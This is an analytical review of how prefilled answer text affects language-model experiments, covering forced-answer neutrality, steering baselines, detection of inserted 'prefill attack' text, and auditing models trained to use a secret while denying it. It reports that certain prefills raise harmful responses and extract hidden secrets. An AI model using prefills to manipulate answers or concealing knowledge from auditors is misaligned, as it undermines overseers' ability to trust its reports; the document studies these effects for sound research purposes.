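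The prefill also seems to reduce the second kind of misreading. When a letter names an option, only a few tokens are likely to follow it, such as a full stop or a closing bracket. Many more can follow "A" when it is an ordinary word. Cappelletti and colleagues' figures imply that, on MMLU, about 42 different tokens followed Llama's valid first letters without the prefill, and about 5 with it.

As a comparison, they added "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the user's message instead. The results were erratic. On ARC Easy, this instruction lowered Llama's accuracy from 90% to 79%, while the prefill raised it from 90% to 95%. This matters for anyone working with newer models that reject prefills, because putting the request in the user's message is a different intervention and can itself affect the answer.

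The prefill doesn't always make a model more likely to begin its reply with a valid letter. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, it lowered the share of Ministral-8B's replies that did so from 94% to 72%. The space at the end of the prefill may be one reason. Many models have tokens that combine a space with the letter after it, and using one of those after the prefill would produce two spaces in a row.

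### Does higher accuracy show neutrality?

A prefix is neutral if the forced answers match the ones the model already favoured, even where those are wrong. A gain in accuracy shows that more of the forced answers are correct, but not that the prefix is more neutral. Suppose a model favours the right answer on 60 of 100 questions before the prefix is added. A neutral prefix would give 60% accuracy. A prefix that corrected 10 of the model's mistakes would give 70%, so a researcher who chose the more accurate prefix would choose the less neutral one.

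With the Gemma models, we can still reasonably attribute most of the gain to reading the models' answers more accurately. A 7- or 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to get much help with an exam question from a dozen generic words, and we know that without the prefill it was about to write "The". This explanation has less support when most first tokens were already valid letters. Qwen-2-7B began with a letter on 86% of the MMLU questions, and the prefill raised its accuracy there by only 0.2 points. Either almost every answer could have stayed the same, or corrections and new mistakes could have nearly cancelled out.

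Cappelletti and colleagues come closer to testing neutrality by comparing prefilled answers with unrestricted ones. They let each model reply freely and had another language model identify the option it chose. On most tests, the two methods were about equally accurate. With Llama-3.1-70B reading the replies, the prefilled answers did noticeably worse on MathQA and ARC Challenge, which the researchers attribute to those tests needing more reasoning. By that explanation, part of the gap is an interruption effect. But they compare accuracy rather than the answers to each question, and two methods with equal accuracy can still disagree on many questions.

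The ten wordings provide better evidence. They ranged from "I choose: " and "My final answer is: " to "Upon careful reflection, the response I find most appropriate is: ". None described the answer as tentative. The researchers report only the average and standard deviation across all ten, so their results don't show how individual phrases compare. They conclude that the method is robust to rewording, and on MMLU the standard deviation was below one point for every model.

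Accuracy varied much more across the ten prefills on Moral Stories. The standard deviation for Mistral-Nemo-12B was 9.0 points, which for ten numbers requires a gap of at least 17 points between the largest and smallest. The best and worst wordings must therefore have produced different letters on at least 17% of the questions. Gemma-7B scored 78% on this test with no prefill, 64% with the default prefill and 70% on average over the ten. All ten wordings are sensible requests for an answer, and it would be hard to guess from reading them which ones lowered the model's accuracy.

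The paper cites a 5.8-point gain from rewording for Phi-4-14B on LogiQA, but this effect is probably not real. On that test and two others, Phi-4's average over the ten wordings is almost the same as Zephyr-7B's score with the default wording, and Zephyr's average is almost the same as Phi-4's default score. It looks as if the two models' figures were swapped in one of the tables. If the mistake is in the main table, Phi-4's average gain from prefilling should be 7.9 points instead of 7.3.

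### Two tokens that start better reasoning

A few inserted tokens can have a far larger effect when the model then writes a long answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied base models, which have been trained to continue text but have not had the further training that makes a chat or reasoning model. Fixing the first two tokens of each response raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. The first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75% without any inserted tokens. For Qwen3-14B, the opening " Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

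The researchers listed 20 openings that the model was fairly likely to write anyway, tried each on 30 other problems, and picked the one after which the model's repeated answers agreed most. Ten openings made with random tokens scored between 27% and 47%, so disturbing the start of the response doesn't help by itself.

The meaning of "Okay" doesn't explain much of its effect either. In the material used for a late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with that word. To test whether this association was responsible, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the material and trained the model again. Fixing "Chicken" as the opening word then gave an accuracy of 37%, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited text. "Okay" gave 38% in the same retrained model. In the original Olmo model, an explicit instruction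 was less effective than "Okay". An automatic search for good openings produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully.", which gave an accuracy of 67%.

Judging a prefix by what its words presuppose, as the table of four prefixes does, can miss associations the model learned in training. For example, if a model has mostly seen "My tentative answer is" in forum posts by people who turned out to be wrong, the phrase might make wrong answers more likely, whatever it means. This example is speculative, but an experimenter who hasn't seen the training data can't rule out such associations by thinking about the phrase.

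The study also includes openings that prompt the model for an answer. In one Olmo problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the response began with a line break and "Answer", the model wrote "Answer: 1002" and stopped. When it began with a blank line and "Okay", the model reasoned for 335 tokens and got the correct total of 1,251.

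Even the spacing before "Answer" seems to matter. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when the answers vary more. The average entropy was 1.46 bits with no fixed opening, 1.50 when "Answer" followed a single line break, and 2.45 when it followed a blank line. Three equally likely answers would give about 1.50 bits, and 2.45 is between the values for five and six. The sample is small, and most answer prefixes are longer than one word. Still, few experimenters would think to report whether they put one line break or two before "Answer:".

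Punctuation and line breaks had an even clearer effect on how Olmo responded to unsafe requests. Its responses were harmful 0.2% of the time when they began with a blank line and "Okay", and 42.4% of the time when they began with "Okay" on the same line, followed by a comma.

The position of a cue matters too. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response gave 69–71% accuracy. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth gave 23–30%, below the 38% the model scored with no insertion. A phrase that helps early in a response can therefore hurt later, so testing an answer prefix before any reasoning doesn't establish its effect halfway through a trace.

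### Why an answer prefix is a different case

The rise from 42% to 78% is not an estimate of how far an answer prefix can move a forced answer, because "Okay" starts a process of reasoning. Olmo's responses grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, and the model worked out its answers in that text. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings produced still longer responses and lower accuracy, but the benefit does depend on the model being able to write before it answers. When a researcher reads only the one token after "The best answer is (", the model can't write out any reasoning first, so the prefix can only affect what the model computes while it processes those few words.

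Most forced-answer experiments also use different models, chat or reasoning models that already start their reasoning in a suitable way. Olmo's reinforcement-learning version gained only 0.3 points from the "Okay" opening with the prompt used in its training. But with a different prompt, the same opening raised its accuracy from 53% to 78%, so further training doesn't fully remove the sensitivity. The effect also varies between model families, and the researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

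"My tentative answer is" works as a request for an answer if the experimenter reads only the next token. If she lets the model keep writing, the prefix could instead become an opening to reasoning, because "tentative" gives the model a reason to check. The model might continue with "B, but let me verify this" and several paragraphs of working, and its final answer would then no longer show what it favoured when it was cut off.

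### When the model notices the insertion

In the cases so far, the inserted words have affected the model as any other text would. A model might also respond to the fact that someone else wrote them. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed which APIs accept prefills, use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell inserted words from its own. They measured it with questions about harmless preferences.

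GPT-5 wrote the questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,527 questions, each with seven paraphrases. They kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued either for the model's usual choice or against it, in one of three places:

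- **In the reasoning:** a passage of thinking that leans towards one option and breaks off mid-sentence
- **In the answer:** an opening of 15 to 30 words that takes a position and also breaks off
- **In an earlier turn:** a complete reply that takes a position, after which the user asks for one final answer

They recorded whether the model's final choice moved away from the inserted position, which they call resistance. They also measured detection by telling the model, in a follow-up question, that some of its earlier text might be the result of a prefill attack and asking it to answer "me" or "not me".

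Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that argued against its usual choice in 34% of cases when the text was in its reasoning, 35% when it was in its answer and 9% when it was in an earlier turn. It never mistook its own text for inserted text. These rates depend on how the researchers ask. When they let the model reason before it replied, its balanced accuracy for insertions in the reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on inserted and genuine text, and guessing gives 50%. Detection fell when the researchers left out the mention of a prefill attack.

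Opus went back to its original preference without detecting anything in 25% of cases when the inserted text was in its reasoning, 28% when it was in an earlier turn and 12% when it was at the start of the answer. One prefill was an argument for organising folders by colour that broke off just before criticising text labels. Opus finished the sentence and then wrote "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". In some other replies, it gave its usual choice with no sign of a change of mind. An experimenter looking only for complaints about tampering would miss both kinds of reply.

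Opus had consistently chosen the same option in all seven paraphrases. When a few sentences of someone else's reasoning for the opposing option were inserted into its own reasoning, it switched to that option 51% of the time and moved away from it the other 49%.

Detection and resistance depend mostly on different features of the inserted text. To vary the style, the researchers had other models rewrite the text while keeping its position and arguments. For Opus 4.5, this multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little or no effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0% when the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus's own replies to imitate.

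This pattern varies by model. Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the position the text took, not on its style, and several open models detected almost nothing. Those models could still respond to style, though. Gemma 3 27B was at chance with ordinary rewriting but detected 96% of prefills in a babyish internet dialect.

### What carries over to a short answer prefix

An answer prefix normally takes no position. "The answer is" doesn't argue for B, so unlike praise for colour-coded folders, it gives the model nothing to resist. Since the position a text takes had by far the largest influence on resistance, a short prefix should cause much less of it. The nearest equivalent would be a mismatch in confidence. If a trace has just shown that the answer must be B, "My tentative answer is" contradicts that certainty, and the model might doubt B or ignore the word "tentative". Nobody seems to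 have tested which it does.

A mismatch in style is more likely. Four or five words contain less evidence of authorship than the passages in these experiments, so detection rates would probably be lower, but even a short phrase can be one the model never uses. Formatting might also reveal the insertion. When Opus explained why it thought text in its reasoning was not its own, 97% of the explanations mentioned odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, but an experimenter who writes a thinking tag into the visible reply, because the API won't accept a prefill in the hidden reasoning, adds the feature Opus mentioned most.

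A model can also detect a prefix and still be influenced by it. In 28% of cases, Opus identified the opposing text at the start of its answer as foreign but still followed it. Asking a model whether it noticed the prefix therefore can't establish whether the prefix is neutral, so the experimenter needs the distribution of answers.

If the experimenter reads only the next token, the model can't write "Actually" and correct itself, so any reaction to the prefix can appear only as a shift in the probabilities. If she lets the model continue, it might write "B. Actually, C fits better". She should then record both letters, since the first is the forced answer and the second comes after further reasoning.

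The results on imitation suggest taking the prefix from the model's own writing. The experimenter could collect the phrases the model uses just before its final answers and insert the most common one. This should make the words less conspicuous, but models usually write "So the answer is" after they have finished working something out. If the phrase is inserted after the second sentence of a trace, it implies that the reasoning is complete when it has hardly begun. The model would seldom write "My tentative answer is", but its meaning would suit that point better.

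## When the prefill produces the result credited to an internal feature

When a researcher combines steering with a prefill, the prefill can also change the model's answers. If the prefill produced part of the baseline's result, comparing the steered runs with that baseline misstates the feature's effect. The prefill can hide a strong feature's effect or exaggerate a weak one's. A baseline without a prefill is no safer if the steered runs have one.

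### Leaving out the prefill-only condition

Suppose a model chooses option A in 20% of ordinary runs, 65% of runs with a prefill, and 70% of runs with both the prefill and steering. A researcher who compares 70% with 20% credits the feature with the full 50-point increase, even though the steered runs also had the prefill. The prefill alone raises the rate by 45 points, and steering adds only 5 more.

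A researcher can easily mistake the effect of the prefill for the effect of steering the feature. She might add "My tentative answer is" to the steered runs to get a clear letter, and leave it out of the ordinary runs because they already end in one. Unless she also tries the prefill without steering, she can't tell from her results which of the two changed the answer.

The same thing can happen with text the model wrote under steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied a case of this and used a prefill to supply the missing condition. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B everyday how-to questions while steering it towards an unrelated concept. They chose the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, many of which match a recognisable concept.

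In one run, the model was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards a feature for body positions. It started by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of them the last attempt scored higher than the first. Without steering, none of the models tested restarted in a total of 7,892 responses. The steered model may restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, but the several sentences it had written about body positions might also be enough to trigger a restart.

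To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic steered responses, inserted them as prefills, and let the model continue without steering:

| Condition | Runs | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
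| No steering, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, no prefill | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

The off-topic text alone was enough to trigger restarts. McKenzie and colleagues accept that explaining these restarts doesn't require an internal monitor. Continued steering seems to make a restart less likely, and it makes the second attempt worse.

The gap between the restart rates is less certain than the finding that text is sufficient. The steered rate is 2–3% here, rather than 7.4%, because the comparison used only questions where the steered model stayed off topic long enough to supply a prefix, which excludes those where it restarted early. The steered runs also contained off-topic text, so they combined the effects of the text and the steering. The closest comparison would insert the same prefix and leave the steering on, but the paper doesn't give a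 restart rate for that.

### Features that may be responding to the text

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for internal features that contribute to restarts and found 26 candidates. Setting these to zero during steered runs lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. When they instead set 26 random features with similar activity to zero, the rate was 7.9%, so the candidates do seem to contribute.

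The 26 features may still be responding to the text rather than the steering. The researchers found them by comparing unsteered answers paired with their own questions to the same answers shuffled among the questions. Because this step involved no steering, the search could only find features that distinguish matched from mismatched text. About half of the 26 were more active on mismatched text, and the others showed little difference or the opposite pattern.

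On 20 new questions, setting all 26 features to zero lowered the share of responses with a successful restart from 5.0% to 3.8%. That is a drop from about 12 responses to 9, which adds little evidence. The restart rate changed much more, from 7.4% to 31.7%, when the researchers changed the prompt to tell the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

McKenzie and colleagues also asked whether recent on-topic text explains why the model stays on topic after a restart, even though the steering is still active. They used 447 responses in which the model had corrected itself and scored the relevance of what it wrote under steering. The average score was 8.7 with no prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic prefix as long as the corrected text. The text that the model had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about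 half of the improvement, and they regard the other half as the main thing left to explain.

Part of that half may come from how the researchers selected the responses. They define a successful correction as one where the last attempt scores higher than the first. If all 447 responses met this definition, the corrected text had already been selected for relevance before the researchers scored it again. The continuations in the other two conditions had not, so the corrected text would have an advantage even if making the correction did nothing to help the model resist the steering.

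### Why the starting rate matters

Even when both runs have the same prefill, the size of the measured effect depends on where the prefill has put the baseline. To see why, it helps to convert a probability $p$ into log-odds:

$$x = \ln \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With two options, the log-odds of A are simply A's logit minus B's. An intervention is worth one logit if it raises this difference by 1, which multiplies the odds of A by $e \approx 2.7$. The table shows what steering worth one logit does from three starting points:

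| Log-odds before steering | Probability before | Probability after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

Suppose the model is evenly split between A and B. Without a prefill, steering the feature raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%. If a prefill has already added four logits in favor of A, raising its probability to 98.2%, the same steering adds only 1.1 points. A researcher who ran each prefilled condition 100 times would expect about 98 A answers without steering and 99 with it, and would probably report that the feature has no effect.

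The opposite happens when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the model gives a certain answer 1.8% of the time, and the same prefill raises this to 50%. Steering then seems to add 23 percentage points, although it would add only 2.9 without the prefill. The researcher has compared the right two conditions and subtracted correctly, but she would be wrong to describe the 23 points as the feature's effect on the model's ordinary behaviour.

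For a small push of $\Delta$ logits, the change in probability is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25. At 98.2% it is about 0.018, so the same push has about a fourteenth of the effect.

If the researcher counts answers, the starting rate also determines how many runs she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 70 runs per condition from a starting rate of 50%, about 570 from 1.8%, and about 1,500 from 98.2%. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids this sampling noise, but it doesn't make the change in percentage points any larger.

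The effect would be one logit in all three rows if it were reported in log-odds. This assumes that the effects of the prefill and the steering add, which may not be true. They could interact if, for instance, the prefill activates the feature itself or makes the model rely on different information.

### When a prefill already reveals the secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found results at both ends of the scale. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, then compared methods of extracting it. An auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from each method's output.

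There were three kinds of secret:

- **Encoded instruction:** Llama 3.3 70B received an instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model followed the instruction but would not reveal it.
- **User's gender:** Gemma 2 9B gave advice that fitted a user of one gender, but denied knowing the user's gender.
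- **Secret word:** Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it.

The researchers tried ten prefills on each kind of model, and the results hardly overlapped:

| Secret | Ending of the most successful prefill | Range across ten prefills |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded instruction | "This secret side constraint decodes to:" | 98–100% |
| User's gender | "The gender I've concluded for you is:" | 44.6–88.0% |
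| Secret word | none worked | 0% |

The first row gives a score for how closely the auditor's guess matched the instruction, and the other two give the share of correct guesses. The results come from the validation sets that the researchers used to choose a prefill for their main tests.

For the encoded instruction, no internal method could add much to the score. Combining one of these prefills with steering could only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. When Cywiński and colleagues added random noise to the activations, the prefills did become less effective.

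An internal method could still test whether the model decodes the instruction before the prefill prompts it to. Llama could already decode some Base64 before the extra training, so a perfect score with the prefill shows that the model can decode the instruction when prompted, but not that it had already done so. Cywiński and colleagues also read the activations at the encoded text, before any answer. What they found there improved the auditor's guesses, which is better evidence that the model decodes the instruction without a prefill.

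The gender results depended heavily on the choice of prefill. The weakest prefills did no better than chance, which is 50% for a guess between two options. The worst one ended with "My analysis shows your gender is:", which doesn't look obviously worse than the best one. If adding an internal intervention brought the success rate to 90% with either prefill, it would seem to contribute 45 points with the worst and 2 points with the best. Choosing the best prefill makes sense when the aim is to find the secret, but it leaves the least room for measuring what anything else contributes.

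The secret word leaves internal methods the most room to improve on prefills, but they did poorly there too. The prefills stopped the model from refusing, but it usually wrote the wrong word, sometimes "secret" itself. Cywiński and colleagues think the training had suppressed the English token for the word, because the same prefill worked far better when they asked for the word in another language. So a prefill can produce the kind of answer the experimenter wants without the right content.

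Adding noise to the activations raised the success rate to at most 2%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The paper's appendix calls this combination "highly effective", but its figures don't support that. They don't show that noise is useless either, because a success rate near 0% can hide a useful intervention, just as a rate near 100% can.

Reading the activations did little to recover the secret word when the prompt demanded the secret directly. The researchers attribute this to the model being able to refuse without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. Adding the prefill "My secret is:" wouldn't solve this, because finding the secret in the activations after the prefill doesn't show that it was active before. The same limitation applies to a probe at the end of an answer prefix.

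### Directions learned from prefilled answers

When the feature isn't fixed in advance, a prefill can affect what the feature is as well as how researchers measure it. Researchers often find a direction by comparing activations on two sets of texts, and those texts may contain words the researchers inserted.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined a standard method of this kind, called contrastive activation addition. The researcher runs the model on a two-option question twice, once with the answer that shows the target behaviour appended and once with the other answer, and records the activations at the answer letter each time. The steering vector $s$ is the average difference between the two sets of activations over many questions, calculated the same way as the direction of Cox and colleagues' probe.

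One set of questions asks whether the model would accept a change to its goals. The prompt might end in "Answer: (A", which accepts the change, or "Answer: (B", which refuses it. Unlike the answer prefixes discussed so far, this prefill contains an answer.

Braun and colleagues compared this format with six others. Some had an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some had five worked examples, and some combined these with the appended answer. For formats without an appended answer, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to choose a letter. They trained a separate vector for each format on 36 sets of questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat.

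They measured how closely the vectors agreed by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. A similarity of 0.07 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, so those two vectors were nearly at right angles.

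The similarities were 0.25 to 0.86 among the formats with an appended answer and 0.32 to 0.44 among those without one. The lowest similarity overall must therefore come from comparing a format that has an appended answer with one that doesn't. Braun and colleagues suggest this is because choosing an answer letter requires different computation from continuing after the letter is already there. With 200 or more training examples, vectors from different samples in the same format had similarities above 0.99, so chance differences between samples don't explain the low value.

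All seven formats nevertheless produced vectors that raised the average preference for the intended behaviour by similar amounts. On roughly a third of the test questions, steering moved the model away from that behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a fuller account of the same experiments, also compares the vectors question by question. They tended to work well on the same sets of questions, but their effects on individual questions were much less similar. The vector from worked examples alone was even negatively correlated with several others. Two vectors can thus have the same label and similar average effects while working on different questions.

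A vector learned from appended answers can also pick up the letters themselves. Suppose the activations at the answer letter are the sum of a part for the behaviour and a part for the letter. If the behaviour is option A in a share $q$ of the training questions, the average difference is

$$s = b + (2q - 1)(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $b$ is the difference due to the behaviour, and $\ell_A - \ell_B$ is the difference due to the letter. With $q = 0.5$, the letter part cancels. With $q = 0.7$, 40% of it remains, and steering along $s$ will push the model towards A whatever A stands for. Real activations probably don't add this exactly, but the example shows why researchers should balance the letters.

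Even with the letters balanced, a direction found just after an answer might represent how the model continues from an answer, which could differ from how it reaches one. Similarly, if a researcher finds a direction at the end of "My tentative answer is" and tests it after the same words, a strong effect might not carry over to ordinary reasoning. Braun raises a similar concern about the comparison of the seven formats, because the test questions used a format that may have favoured vectors trained on appended answers.

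High agreement between the training examples doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. When the prompts included an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the final one on most sets of questions. But the pairs in a set seem to have contained the same two instructions, so part of this agreement may come from the repeated wording. The resulting vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

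### When the hint stays in the prompt

The prefill may also lead the model to copy an answer given away elsewhere in the prompt, and the copied answer will look like an early decision.

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to detect a model that relies on a shortcut but writes ordinary-looking reasoning. They compared the reasoning of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on two versions of 50 school mathematics problems. The ordinary version contained only the problem, while the hinted version ended with "Hint: the answer is" and the correct number.

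They cut each reasoning trace every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers at each cut. They then found the first cut in each trace where at least four of the five answers matched the model's own final answer. The median position of this cut was 73% of the way through the trace in the ordinary version and 3% in the hinted version.

The measure distinguished the two versions well. The ordinary trace reached the threshold later than the hinted one in 43 of the 50 problems. The difference was even clearer among the 40 problems that the model solved in both versions, so wrong answers alone don't explain it.

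However, the hint was still in the prompt when the model gave its forced answers. Shen and colleagues say they kept it there intentionally and were not testing whether the reasoning so far contained the answer. In the median hinted trace, every forced answer at every cut matched the final one, as we would expect if the model could read the number from the prompt whenever it had to answer.

This doesn't undermine their method for flagging suspicious traces, because they want to detect shortcuts in the prompt. But it limits what "commitment" means in this study. The forced answers show that the model could get an answer from the prompt and the reasoning together, not that it had settled on one.

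Shen and colleagues didn't examine internal features, but the same leak could mislead someone who did. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is active early in hinted traces and inactive early in ordinary ones. It could just indicate that the prompt contains a hint, but she might call it a commitment feature. If she then removes it, the model could still copy the number from the hint in the prompt without using that direction. The forced answers would stay the same, and she might conclude that the direction has no influence on the decision.

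One remedy is to keep the hinted reasoning but remove the hint before forcing the answer. Carlon and colleagues did something similar with their instruction to reason concisely, and the result changed only slightly. The change could be much larger with a hint that states the answer. Removing the hint still isn't a perfect test, because the trace may repeat the number or mention the hint.

### Keeping the prefill and changing the internal state

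A better design keeps every visible word the same and varies only the activations. Lindsey (2025) did this with a deliberately out-of-place prefill in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether Claude models have any awareness of their own internal states. This experiment tested whether the models can tell an intended output from an accidental one.

The prefill made Claude Opus 4.1 reply with the word "bread" where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change, adding a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations before the prefilled reply. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

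The prefilled word was the same in both conversations, so prefill awareness based only on style or content can't explain why the model disowned the word in one and accepted it in the other. Adding the vector could make acceptance more likely only because the model didn't already accept every prefilled word without it. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether a reply was its own.

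One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection addresses the problem that McKenzie and colleagues found. It requires that an internal state influence the model's report through the activations, not through text the model has already written. Lindsey points out that a model steered to obsess over a concept may recognise this from its own output after a few sentences.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. In successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before its reply contained anything that could have revealed the concept. When the injection was at a suitable layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 did this and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one.

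The "bread" effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models, and Lindsey describes the models' introspective abilities in general as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Several mechanisms could also explain the result. For example, adding the vector might simply make "bread" a likely next word, and the model might then accept any word it would have been likely to write. It would then be comparing the actual word with a prediction, without a separate record of an intention.

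The experiment also measures what the model writes about a word after the word has appeared. Since the prefill supplied "bread" in both conversations, the result can't show whether the injected state would have led the model to write the word without a prefill.

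## How to separate the prefill's effect from the feature's

To separate the two effects, a researcher has to vary the prefill and the steering independently. This takes four conditions: neither, steering only, prefill only, and both. The earlier example had three of them, with the model choosing option A in 20% of ordinary runs, 65% of runs with the prefill and 70% of runs with both. Suppose that steering without the prefill gives 22%. The table shows each rate with its log-odds in brackets:

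| | No steering | Steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 20% (−1.39) | 22% (−1.27) | 2 points, 0.12 logits |
| Prefill | 65% (0.62) | 70% (0.85) | 5 points, 0.23 logits |
| Effect of the prefill | 45 points, 2.01 logits | 48 points, 2.11 logits | |

Steering adds 2 percentage points without the prefill and 5 with it. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

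$$I = (p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{prefill}}) - (p_{\text{steering}} - p_{\text{neither}}) = (70 - 65) - (22 - 20) = 3$$

Of the rise from 20% to 70%, 45 points therefore come from the prefill alone, 2 come from steering alone, and 3 appear only when the researcher combines them. This interaction is 0.11 in logits.

Some of the 3 points come from the higher starting rate. If steering had added 0.12 logits in both rows, it would have raised the prefilled rate from 65% to 67.7%. The interaction would then be 0.7 percentage points but zero in logits.

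Whether a prefill makes a feature's effect larger or smaller can depend on which of the two scales is used. Suppose steering raises the rate of an answer from 2% to 5% without a prefill, and from 50% to 60% with one. In percentage points, the effect is more than three times as large with the prefill (10 versus 3). In logits, it is less than half as large (0.41 versus 0.95), because going from 2% to 5% multiplies the odds by 2.6, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. Percentage points suit claims about how often the model's behaviour changes, while logits suit claims about how strongly the feature pushes the model toward the answer. A researcher who reports all four rates lets readers calculate both.

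Logits calculated from average rates can be misleading, though. Suppose steering adds exactly one logit on every question, but half the questions start at 1.8% and the other half at 98.2%. The average rate rises from 50% to 52%, which looks like an effect of 0.08 logits. A researcher who can read the token probabilities should calculate the effect in logits for each question and then average.

In the runs without a prefill, the model usually continues freely until it answers, so it reasons for longer than it does with the prefill. The 45 points therefore combine the effect of the inserted words with the effect of cutting the model's reasoning short. The four conditions can't separate these two effects from each other, but they do separate both from the effect of steering.

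### Correcting for a prefix's own leaning

Two methods from 2021 try to remove a prompt's bias towards an answer by calculation. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt. When they reordered four examples of film-review classification, one version's accuracy ranged from 54% to 93%. To measure the bias, they replaced the text to be classified with "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 then gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%.

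Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability $p_i$ by the probability $c_i$ that the answer gets on the empty question. Rescaling makes the results add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 on a real question and 0.80 on the empty one. Dividing each answer's probability on the real question by its probability on the empty one gives 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 for "yes" and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 for "no". The corrected probability of "yes" is 0.875 / (0.875 + 1.5), or about 0.37, so the answer changes to "no". This happens because "yes", though still more likely than "no" on the real question, was less likely there than on the empty one.

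Zhao and colleagues reported average accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points. To apply the method to an answer prefix, an experimenter would keep the prefix and replace the question. The correction would then adjust for the effect of everything left in the prompt, along with any bias the model has toward certain letters, so it wouldn't isolate the prefix's effect.

The correction in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) looks similar but addresses a different problem. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option listed is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't an option. The correct idea therefore loses probability to wordings that don't count. They divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short phrase, such as "? the answer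 is:", with no question. If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.1% after the question and 0.001% after the phrase, its score is 100. If "Puddle" has 0.5% and 0.1%, its score is only 5, although it is the more likely continuation. (The percentages are invented.)

Compared with choosing the most probable option, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 74% to 63% on ARC Easy. Competition between wordings matters less when the options are labeled with letters. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that listing lettered options and giving one worked example put nearly all the probability on the listed answers.

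### How well the corrections work

Later studies found that both corrections are unreliable, partly because "N/A" isn't always neutral. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a task where the model judges whether a sentence follows from a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, so the model leans towards saying that the sentence follows. Zhou and colleagues therefore average each answer's score over a batch of real questions and subtract that average. But if "yes" is the right answer to most of those questions, this method will treat part of the model's knowledge as bias.

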